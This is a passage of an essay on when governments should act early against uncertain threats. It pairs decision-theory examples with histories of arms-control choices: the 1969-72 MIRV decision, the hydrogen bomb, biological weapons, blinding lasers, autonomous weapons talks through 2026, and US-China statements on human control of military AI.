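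Most decisions involve both kinds. Pindyck gives an example in which a policy to end the emission of a pollutant costs $2 billion that nobody can recover. The standard test favours adopting it at once, by $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years, and then adopting it only if the damage per ton proves high, is better than adopting it at once by $0.087 billion. But if the pollutant disperses at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer and acting at once is better by $0.162 billion. If he also widens the range of possible damage while keeping its average the same, waiting is better even with the slower dispersal. The gain from waiting comes from avoiding the regret of having spent the money if the damage turns out to be low, and a wider range makes that regret larger.

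So greater uncertainty alone does not justify acting early. In climate policy, though, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that under realistic assumptions the irreversibility of the damage is typically the dominant factor, which favours an early carbon tax over waiting.

The threshold also depends on whether early action can be reversed. In the two-period model so far, a government that acts on a false alarm loses the whole 20. If it could recover half of that by cancelling the measure, the threshold with e2 = 0.4 would fall from 0.29 to 10/(10 + 50), or about 0.17. If early action against a false threat instead did a further 80 of lasting damage, as an invasion might, the threshold would rise to 100/(100 + 50), or about 0.67. Two measures that differ only in the consequences of acting on a false alarm can thus require very different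 amounts of evidence.

The word "irreversible" also has two meanings, which the model represents differently. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time does not run backwards, and distinguishes losing flexibility from losing something unique. Lost flexibility appears in the model as a low e2 or an unrecoverable cost, while the loss of something unique, such as a city or a people, is part of L. A government that calls a danger irreversible should say which it means, because a very large L is a reason to act early only if acting later would avert less of it.

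### Paying a little to keep the later choice

So far the government has had no control over e2. Suppose it can pay 5 now for preparations that keep e2 at 0.8 rather than 0.4. If the threat is real, it pays 5 for the preparations and 20 for the late measure, and suffers 20 of harm.

| | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is false | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act now** | 30 | 20 | 20 + 10p |
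| **Wait** | 80 | 0 | 80p |
| **Pay 5, then wait** | 45 | 5 | 5 + 40p |

Preparing beats waiting when 5 + 40p is less than 80p, which means p is above 0.125. It beats acting now when 5 + 40p is less than 20 + 10p, which means p is below 0.5. Preparing is therefore the best choice when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 23 for acting now, 24 for waiting and 17 for preparing. A cabinet split evenly between acting and waiting would be debating two options that differ by only 1, and would overlook a third that reduces the expected loss by at least 6.

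The range is wide because preparation costs only 5. As that cost rises the range narrows, and above about 11.4 preparing is not the best choice at any value of p. Preparation also has to improve e2. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms choosing whether to deploy AI, wait or run a small pilot, finds that a pilot has value "only because it changes the capability available" at the later decision. A study that leaves e2 at 0.4 costs 5 and has no benefit, and the junior-level studies that Kissinger complained of may often have been of this kind.

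Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct follows the same logic, since it also means giving something up early to make late action more effective.

### When nobody can state the probability

The comparison depends on p, and for many threats nobody can say what p is. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but a government guessing at a rival's plans has no such run of similar cases, and its experts may disagree about which cases are similar. Economists and planners call this deep uncertainty, and critics of expected-value reasoning object that in these conditions the calculation only disguises a guess. A minister can pick the value of p that supports the decision he already prefers, such as 0.4 to act or 0.2 to wait.

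A government that waits still has to judge p, because waiting makes sense only if p is below the threshold. But it often does not need a precise estimate. Disagreement among its advisers matters to the decision only if their estimates fall on different sides of a threshold. If the estimates run from 0.15 to 0.45, they differ by a factor of three, but preparing is the best choice at every value in that range.

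If the estimates run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, the government needs a rule that doesn't use probabilities. It could choose the option with the least bad worst case. In the table, that option is acting now, with a worst case of 30, compared with 45 for preparing and 80 for waiting. Or it could choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one would have been. The maximum regret is 20 for acting now, 15 for preparing and 50 for waiting, so this rule favours preparing. If early action against a false threat also does the further 80 of damage, its worst case becomes 100, and both rules favour preparing.

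These rules also have a serious defect, because they give a threat with one chance in a thousand the same weight as one with an even chance. A government that spent 5 to prepare for each of a hundred remote dangers would spend 500, five times the harm that any one of them could do. Even a very rough judgement of which dangers are more likely is useful, and I think deep uncertainty is a reason to distrust small differences in p, but not to discard p.

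### When knowledge comes only from use

In the model, the government learns the truth in the second period without having to do anything. If it didn't, waiting would gain nothing, which is why the OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A government that will know no more later should act at once if the measure is worth taking at all. With these numbers, that means acting when p is above 20/90, or about 0.22, whether e2 is 0.4 or 0.8.

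The choice between adopting a new technology early and waiting may itself determine how much anyone learns about it. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice on this point. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, however few industries use the technology. They also assume that industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. Society therefore does best to adopt slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly confident that a disaster is unlikely.

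Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which wider use of the technology makes a harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and a harm of 3 in each if the technology is dangerous. A planner considering only one period would adopt it if the chance of danger were below one third. But full adoption in the first period shows whether the technology is dangerous, and if use is reversible, the planner can stop before the second. Ignoring discounting, adoption is then worthwhile up to a chance of one half. Delay would avoid some harm, but the planner would learn nothing from it about whether the technology is dangerous.

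Gans finds that much of the case for caution returns when adoption cannot be reversed. The best choice may then be partial adoption, an experiment that gives up something to gain information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, which considers the release of genetically modified organisms, finds that even the usual case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings information.

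Learning by doing also works only if society survives the harm and can use what it learned. In Gans's model it can, because the damage is limited to each period's use and the planner can still choose afterwards. His argument therefore applies much better to fraud or faulty advice than to a weapon that might start a war, since a war could destroy the ability to choose again.

### When a rival reacts

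The model also treats the threat as independent of the government's choice, but a rival may change its mind in response to early action. Suppose early action turns a harmless rival hostile half the time. With e2 = 0.4, the threshold rises only from 0.29 to about 0.33, because the measure would also prevent most of the harm from the rival it provoked. The threshold would rise much more if the rival responded in a way the measure could not stop.

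A race is a harder problem because each side's decision to wait affects the other's. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing a technology, which raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. They note that the model may also apply to states. While the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops too.

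If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because the firm that stops first knows its rival will notice and follow. If they find out too slowly, it is possible that neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. Even when they find out sooner, each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and the technology advances further during this delay. Both firms also keep racing if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can even make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm then loses less by waiting for confirmation.

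For a government in such a race, e1 also depends on what the rival does. A limit on a dangerous technology might avert 90 per cent of the harm if the rival adopts it too, but only 10 per cent if the rival carries on. Adopting the limit alone would therefore avert at most 10 and cost 20, so it is not worth doing even if the threat is certain.

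## Kissinger's own decision on multiple-warhead missiles, 1969 to 1972

Kissinger got the chance to follow his own advice almost as soon as he entered the White House in January 1969. Five months earlier, the United States had begun flight-testing a system that put several warheads on one missile and sent each to a different target. The Soviet Union had tested no such system. Kissinger and President Nixon could try to negotiate a ban while only one side was close to having the weapon, or they could build it and expect the Soviets to do the same.

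The Nixon administration chose to build multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs). *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), an archival history of the decision, calls this the "MIRV mistake", and Kissinger later came close to agreeing.

### What the weapon changed

MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle. A MIRV system can send each of a missile's warheads to a different city or missile silo. Earlier missiles with several warheads could only scatter them around one target.

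A simple example shows why this mattered. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at every enemy silo in case one misses. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. If every missile on both sides carries three accurate warheads, the attacker needs only 667 missiles and can destroy 3,000 warheads by using about 2,000. The attacker could still expect retaliation from missiles on submarines, which would survive. But in a crisis, each side would know that its land-based missiles were worth far more if it fired them first. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, called such a missile a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

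MIRV also made arms limits harder to verify. Satellites and radar can detect a flight test, but they can't show how many warheads a missile in a closed silo carries. American intelligence agencies told the government in July 1968 that they could detect MIRV tests but could not later tell a MIRV missile from an ordinary one. A ban without on-site inspections therefore had to stop testing before either side had tested enough to trust the system.

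### 1968 and 1969: the ban that nobody proposed

President Johnson had approved the MIRV programme in 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Enough warheads could overwhelm them. The State Department and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, expected the Soviet Union to copy MIRV and opposed the programme. The first test took place on 16 August 1968. Johnson hoped to open arms talks that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia a few days after the test prevented this.

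In his 1968 essay on American foreign policy, Kissinger had already listed the political and military implications of MIRV among the subjects a new administration should review quickly.

In April 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator, urged Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately halt MIRV tests. Kissinger advised against it in May because it "would tie your hand on strategic arms questions". By June the United States had carried out seven MIRV tests of Minuteman, its main land-based missile, and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. In July a House member introduced a resolution seeking an agreement with Moscow and a suspension of re-entry vehicle tests (Congressional Record, 1969).

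The most developed proposal came from Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was to lead the American delegation. He wanted both countries to "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no ABMs. His agency forecast that 400 of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, the SS-9s, could eventually deliver 3,200 accurate warheads against about 1,000 Minuteman silos. According to Kieninger, two of Kissinger's staff, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Lawrence Lynn, came to support the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to put the plan to the Soviet side.

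Officials also argued over how far the Soviet Union had got with MIRVs. According to History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA*, CIA director Richard Helms spent most of 1969 insisting that the Soviet Union had not tested them on the SS-9. The White House wanted a more alarming estimate to help get its ABM system, Safeguard, through Congress, and eventually pushed Helms to weaken his estimate. But his original estimate was better news for arms control, because a test ban would work best if Moscow had not begun testing.

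The two countries held exploratory talks in Helsinki from November to December 1969. Nixon did not let Smith raise MIRV or sound out the Soviet delegates about it, and the Soviet delegates did not raise it either.

### 1970: two proposals that could not meet

The next round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) was due to open in Vienna in April 1970. On 13 March, Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, set out the case for a MIRV ban combined with very low ABM limits. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, Spiers (1970) expected that without limits the United States would move ahead at first and have more than 7,000 warheads by 1976. But the Soviet SS-9 could carry about seven times the payload of the American Minuteman, and he thought the Soviet Union could have 4,600 warheads by the end of the decade, 3,300 of them able to destroy hardened silos.

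Spiers also saw why Moscow might refuse a test ban. The United States had already tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence, so a ban would have kept the Soviet Union well behind.

Two weeks later, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger (1970) asked officials to prepare four options for Nixon, only one of which banned MIRVs. On 9 April the Senate debated a resolution by Brooke and John Cooper, another Republican, for a mutual freeze on testing and deploying new strategic weapons. The Democratic leadership also backed it, and it passed by 72 votes to 6 (Congressional Record, 1970).

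The two delegations then made opposite offers:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Flight tests** | Banned | Allowed |
| **Production** | Allowed | Banned |
| **Deployment** | Banned | Banned |
| **Inspections on the ground** | Required | None |

Each side's proposal left out the restriction that would have hurt that side most. The American terms would have let the United States build and store a weapon it had already tested, while preventing the Soviet Union from developing one. The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and neither government could have checked what the other's factories were making.

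Kieninger argues that Kissinger designed the American offer to fail, adding the inspections because he knew Moscow would refuse them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gave much the same account in his memoirs. He recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had. In *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon adds that Washington demanded inspections of Soviet air-defence missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Krepon also quotes Kissinger's memoirs, where Kissinger wrote that the offer would create a "positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

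### The window closes

The first Minuteman missiles with MIRVs entered service in June 1970, and the United States finished its main test series that summer. After that, Moscow had little to gain from a ban on flight tests alone.

In July Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum about the danger to American land-based missiles once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. It is apparently the paper in the State Department's list of documents from the talks, *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. Winston Lord, an aide, had told Kissinger that the paper's forecast was so negative that one wondered why they would want an agreement at all. Nixon called it "a very thoughtful paper" and suggested showing it to almost nobody.

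Outside advisers kept pressing for a ban. John McCloy, a veteran of several administrations, chaired an official advisory committee on arms control, which included Dean Rusk, a former secretary of state. On 1 December McCloy wrote to Nixon that new SS-9 tests suggested a real Soviet MIRV programme, and that possibly the last chance to stop it was slipping away. He admitted the evidence was inconclusive, but argued that "it is not in our security interest to wait to be sure". In the 1950s, Kissinger had written much the same about other governments.

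McCloy's committee proposed a standstill in which the Soviet Union would stop flight tests and the United States would restrain its deployment for a fixed period while the two governments explored a ban. If the Soviet Union resumed testing, American monitors would notice and the United States could quickly start fitting MIRVs again. Under the model in the previous section, a government that is unsure does better to take a step like this, which sacrifices little and is easy to reverse. The standstill would have kept a later ban possible without committing either side to one.

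In his reply of 24 December, Kissinger (1970) doubted that the Soviet interest in a ban was serious. He wrote that Soviet delegates had been "extremely coy" when Americans probed them, and that the Soviet programme had advanced in the meantime. He promised that the letter would be fully considered in studies already under way. As an academic, he had complained that officials responded to such warnings by commissioning another study.

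Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow in May 1972. A treaty limited each country to two anti-ballistic missile sites, and a five-year interim agreement capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. The interim agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, and Kissinger relied on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) in arguing for it. His deputy, Alexander Haig, put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, estimated that MIRVs would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without new launchers.

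### Paying more for less

The American lead shrank quickly. In spring 1973, Kissinger told Nixon in *SALT MIRV Limitations* that limits on MIRV appeared to be "the critical issue" in the talks. Every agency on the National Security Council now agreed that the United States should give up some freedom of action to restrain the Soviet programme. Nixon approved a proposal under which the United States would keep MIRVs on 350 Minuteman missiles, instead of the planned 550, and the Soviet Union would have none on land.

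Brezhnev flatly rejected it in May. That August Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

In March 1974, according to the memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Brezhnev offered to limit the United States to 1,100 MIRV missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,000. Kissinger thought the margin was too small. That November, in Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Ford settled on 1,320 for each side. According to the same excerpts, the Soviet Union later exceeded the 1,000 missiles that Washington had found intolerable.

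*Reflections the SALT Process* gives an estimate from the Carter years that the United States and the Soviet Union had each added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. Both arsenals eventually passed 10,000 warheads.

| Date | What Washington knew | What it did not know | The limit it could still seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1969** | MIRVs on Soviet heavy missiles would threaten Minuteman | Whether Moscow would accept a test ban | A test ban before either side had a proven system |
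| **April 1970** | It could deploy without further tests | Whether Moscow would accept being frozen behind | A wider ban that also stopped American production |
| **December 1970** | The Soviet Union was probably working on MIRVs | How soon they would be accurate | A halt to Soviet tests in return for a pause in American deployment |
| **Spring 1973** | Soviet MIRVs were close | How many Moscow would deploy | A one-sided freeze, or shared numerical limits |
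| **November 1974** | Soviet deployment had begun | How large the Soviet force would become | A high ceiling for both sides |

### Kissinger's regret and his defence

At a press briefing soon after the Vladivostok summit, Kissinger said of 1969 and 1970, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon dates the briefing to 3 December 1974 and places it in Vladivostok. But the summit had ended on 24 November, so if the date is right, Kissinger was probably speaking about Vladivostok from somewhere else.

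Kissinger told the Senate in 1979 that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. In 1983, he argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* for eliminating multiple warheads within perhaps ten years.

Critics argued that Kissinger had been warned. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* recalled him suggesting that nobody had explained to him where MIRVs would lead, and replied that the Senate had done so. In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon goes further, arguing that Kissinger and every other important participant knew what would follow and found the risk acceptable.

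Kissinger's strongest defence is that MIRV was a "crucial" counterweight to the Soviet Union, which was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year during the talks while the United States added none. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later wrote that no other response was feasible because many members of Congress were so hostile to defence spending. This is a serious reason for wanting MIRVs, but it depends on the Soviet Union not putting them on its own larger missiles, or on the American lead lasting long enough to be useful. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement. He was probably right about those five years, but the danger Spiers had described lay mostly after them.

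The argument about verification is weaker. Inspectors would have helped to check a ban on deployment or production, but McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought that the United States could monitor a MIRV ban without them. The Pentagon had one reasonable worry, that the Soviet Union might secretly turn air-defence missiles into ABMs, against which the United States would want more warheads. The committee concluded that limits on upgrading those missiles could make this risk very low.

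Nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to a ban. The Soviet proposal in Vienna allowed testing, and Soviet leaders had resisted an earlier American proposal for a freeze because they were behind. But McCloy pointed out that nobody had offered them a test ban that was combined with a production ban and not tied to inspections.

Domestic pressure came from both sides. The Joint Chiefs wanted MIRVs. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and sharp ABM limits and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. But the Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a freeze, and the two men were willing to defy hawks over China. Nixon also wanted to trade progress on arms control for Soviet help in Vietnam. Kissinger told Laird in October 1969 that Smith's moratorium would "run counter to that other game we are playing".

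### Lacking knowledge and not acting on it

The main obstacle to a test ban seems to have been Nixon and Kissinger's priorities rather than missing knowledge. By mid-1969 Kissinger's staff had a forecast good enough to justify seeking a ban, and the best opportunity for one lasted until about the summer of 1970. In the terms used earlier, t_K came roughly a year before t_S. Washington had time to make the offer, but Nixon and Kissinger valued the weapon and their freedom to bargain more than the ban.

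Forecasters got the timing wrong. In 1969 the arms control agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978, while in December 1970 McCloy cited intelligence suggesting that a new warhead might be deployable within a year. Soviet deployment began between those dates, in 1974. But both forecasts supported an early ban, and a more precise date would not have changed that advice.

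The most important unknown was whether Moscow would accept a ban on MIRVs, and the government could have learned that only by making an acceptable offer. An offer carried some political risk at home, and the Soviets might well have refused it, but the administration would have learned in 1969 whether a ban was possible, while it still had something to trade. When the administration did become eager for limits in 1973, the theory of what MIRVs would do had hardly changed, but the Soviet Union was about to acquire them, so the United States had more to gain from a ban.

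The MIRV programme was itself early action on a conjecture, so Kissinger's old advice to act boldly on a conjecture would not have settled the matter. The Pentagon wanted extra warheads in case the Soviet Union built a nationwide ABM system, and in 1970 Spiers reported an estimate that the Soviet Union could have 2,100 interceptors by the end of the decade. At the time it had 64 launchers around Moscow, and the 1972 treaty ruled out a nationwide system. By then the United States had deployed MIRVs and was relying on them to offset the larger number of Soviet missiles, so it kept them after the original reason for them had largely gone.

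## Arms limits agreed before or after a weapon was understood

When Nixon and Kissinger decided on MIRV, the weapon was nearly ready and its effects were fairly easy to foresee. Other governments have considered limits on weapons that nobody yet knew how to build, and on weapons that armies were already using. In the five cases below, timing mattered, but so did the value of the weapon to the states that would have to give it up.

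### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Some scientists and officials in Washington wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory.

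All eight members who met that October advised against the crash programme. They did not know whether the weapon would work, though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Six wanted the United States to set an example by renouncing it outright. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Fermi and Rabi thought monitors would probably detect a rival's test, and that the United States could answer a breach with the atomic bombs it already had.

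President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. His advisers had told him that the Soviet Union could build one too, and he saw no acceptable alternative. They were right about the Soviet Union, whose physicists had begun studying the idea in the 1940s. But nobody in Washington yet knew how to build the bomb. Calculations made during 1950 suggested that the favoured design would fail, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable one until early 1951.

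By 1952 the Americans had a device to test. A State Department panel on disarmament, again led by Oppenheimer, with McGeorge Bundy as secretary, proposed postponing the test, which was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. The panel wanted time to offer Moscow an agreement that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. No government could rely on such a bomb without exploding one, and other countries would detect so large an explosion. A test ban could therefore block the weapon without inspectors on anyone's territory. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the United States could soon carry out the postponed test.

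Truman's advisers rejected the proposal, and the test went ahead on schedule. The device yielded 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and one comparable in design to the American device in November 1955.

Moscow might not have agreed to limits. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. This is a strong objection to the version of the 1949 advice that relied on example. It is weaker against the 1952 proposal, which relied on detection. Stalin died in March 1953, so delaying the offer by a few months would have put it before new leaders.

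Waiting would probably have been fairly safe. Two weeks after the hydrogen test, the United States exploded an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, enough to destroy most cities. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have held back without serious danger. In the two-period model, postponement was the preparation that gives up little and keeps a later choice open. Some months before the opportunity passed, Truman's government knew enough to justify waiting, as Nixon's did with MIRV.

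### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon against a halt to MIRV tests, but he also ordered a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. That review led Nixon to renounce biological weapons altogether on 25 November and confine research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The United States understood biological weapons quite well by then. It had worked on them since 1943, and its trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread live germs over very large areas. Generals still saw little use for the weapons, because the germs took days to make anyone ill, the wind could carry them the wrong way, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, also argued that biological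 weapons were cheap and that American research would show poorer countries how to make them, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal was better off if nobody developed them.

The US government did not know whether the Soviet Union would also give up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, but it has no inspections. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted these terms partly because the Soviet government would not admit inspectors and partly because they thought they were giving up little.

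The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it used a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but the West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

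For most of those twenty years, then, other governments learned very little by waiting. The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Washington had no inspection reports to show them otherwise.

The American renunciation still looks like a sound decision, because it did not depend on Soviet compliance. If the Soviet Union had attacked with anthrax, the United States would have replied with nuclear weapons whether or not it had kept its own biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have now joined the convention, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons, but the convention failed at the harder task of restraining a determined rival.

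### Blinding lasers, 1995

By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could burn an enemy soldier's retina. Nobody had used them on any scale, but eye specialists already knew what a strong laser did to the retina and that they could not repair the damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross gathered such experts between 1989 and 1991, and campaigners compared the weapon to poison gas. It was still unclear how useful the lasers would be in battle and how far they would spread. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army was close to producing a rifle-mounted laser for use against enemy optics. The Pentagon cancelled the US Army's laser that October.

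The same month, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against blinding lasers. The convention is a 1980 framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons. The laser protocol covers only weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and damage enemy sensors, even if someone is blinded by accident.

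More than 100 states have joined the ban, and no army appears to have fielded the weapon widely since. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count it among the bans that have worked remarkably well so far. It has no inspectors, but armies give up little by observing it because they have many other ways to disable a soldier.

The protocol is the favourite precedent of campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, writes in Lawfare that they cite it because it is one of the few bans to have come before a weapon was in general use. She argues that it is a poor precedent because autonomous weapons share few traits with blinding lasers or any other weapon that states have successfully banned.

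### Autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued rules in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, before international talks began. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some uses, such as defending ships and bases against sudden attack. A revision in January 2023 kept this approach.

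The directive adds checks to a decision but bans nothing, so the department can still decide either way. A later government can rewrite the directive without consulting anyone. This flexibility made it easy to adopt when officials knew little about how the technology would develop, but it also gives rivals little reason to rely on it.

Talks on autonomous weapons began at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, under the convention that had produced the ban on blinding lasers. The delegates had trouble defining these weapons. Some naval guns had been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically since around 1980, and few governments wanted to give them up. Opponents of a treaty could also argue that the more alarming weapons did not exist yet.

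The war in Ukraine weakened that reply and also gave armies more to lose from a ban. Both sides jam the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone through the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An army that gave it up might need four or more times as many drones to hit the same number of targets.

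In most of these attacks a person still picks the target. But a drone that can follow a truck chosen by its pilot already has much of the equipment needed to find one on its own. An inspector examining the airframe could not tell what the next software update would let the drone do. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) mentions media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Such systems had not been widely deployed by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

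That month the convention's 128 member states held a review conference, which was to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, which must include some outside the convention, and about a dozen against. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, names the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents, who argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, while the conference chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol.

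The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed the binding protocol early in the week, but by about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to mentioning prohibitions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

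Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News reports the same outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could also be seen as half empty. The more pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, because either the United States or Russia can still veto binding rules in 2028, and by then their armies may depend on these weapons much more.

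Kissinger's dilemma is only part of the explanation. The talks came too early to define the weapon and then too late to limit it, but the United States also objected in 2026 that the law already covered these weapons, and twelve years of further evidence had not removed that objection. As with MIRV, the governments with the most to give up appear to have valued the weapon more than a limit on it.

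### Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 to 2026

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. China's official summary echoed the statement, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

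This limit came early, since neither government is known to have planned to let a computer order a nuclear strike. It also required almost nothing new of Washington, whose 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning and approves the option the system ranks first is still making the decision, but the statement did not say whether that would count as human control. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

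A political statement does not bind later presidents as a treaty does, but neither government appears to have disowned this one. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

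The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the principle far beyond nuclear weapons, but his wording varied. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to any "major military operation". A drone that picks out a single truck would fall under the first wording but probably not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Two days after the meeting, American diplomats in Geneva left a conference that had declined to promise any binding rule on the subject.

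### Research on why some bans hold

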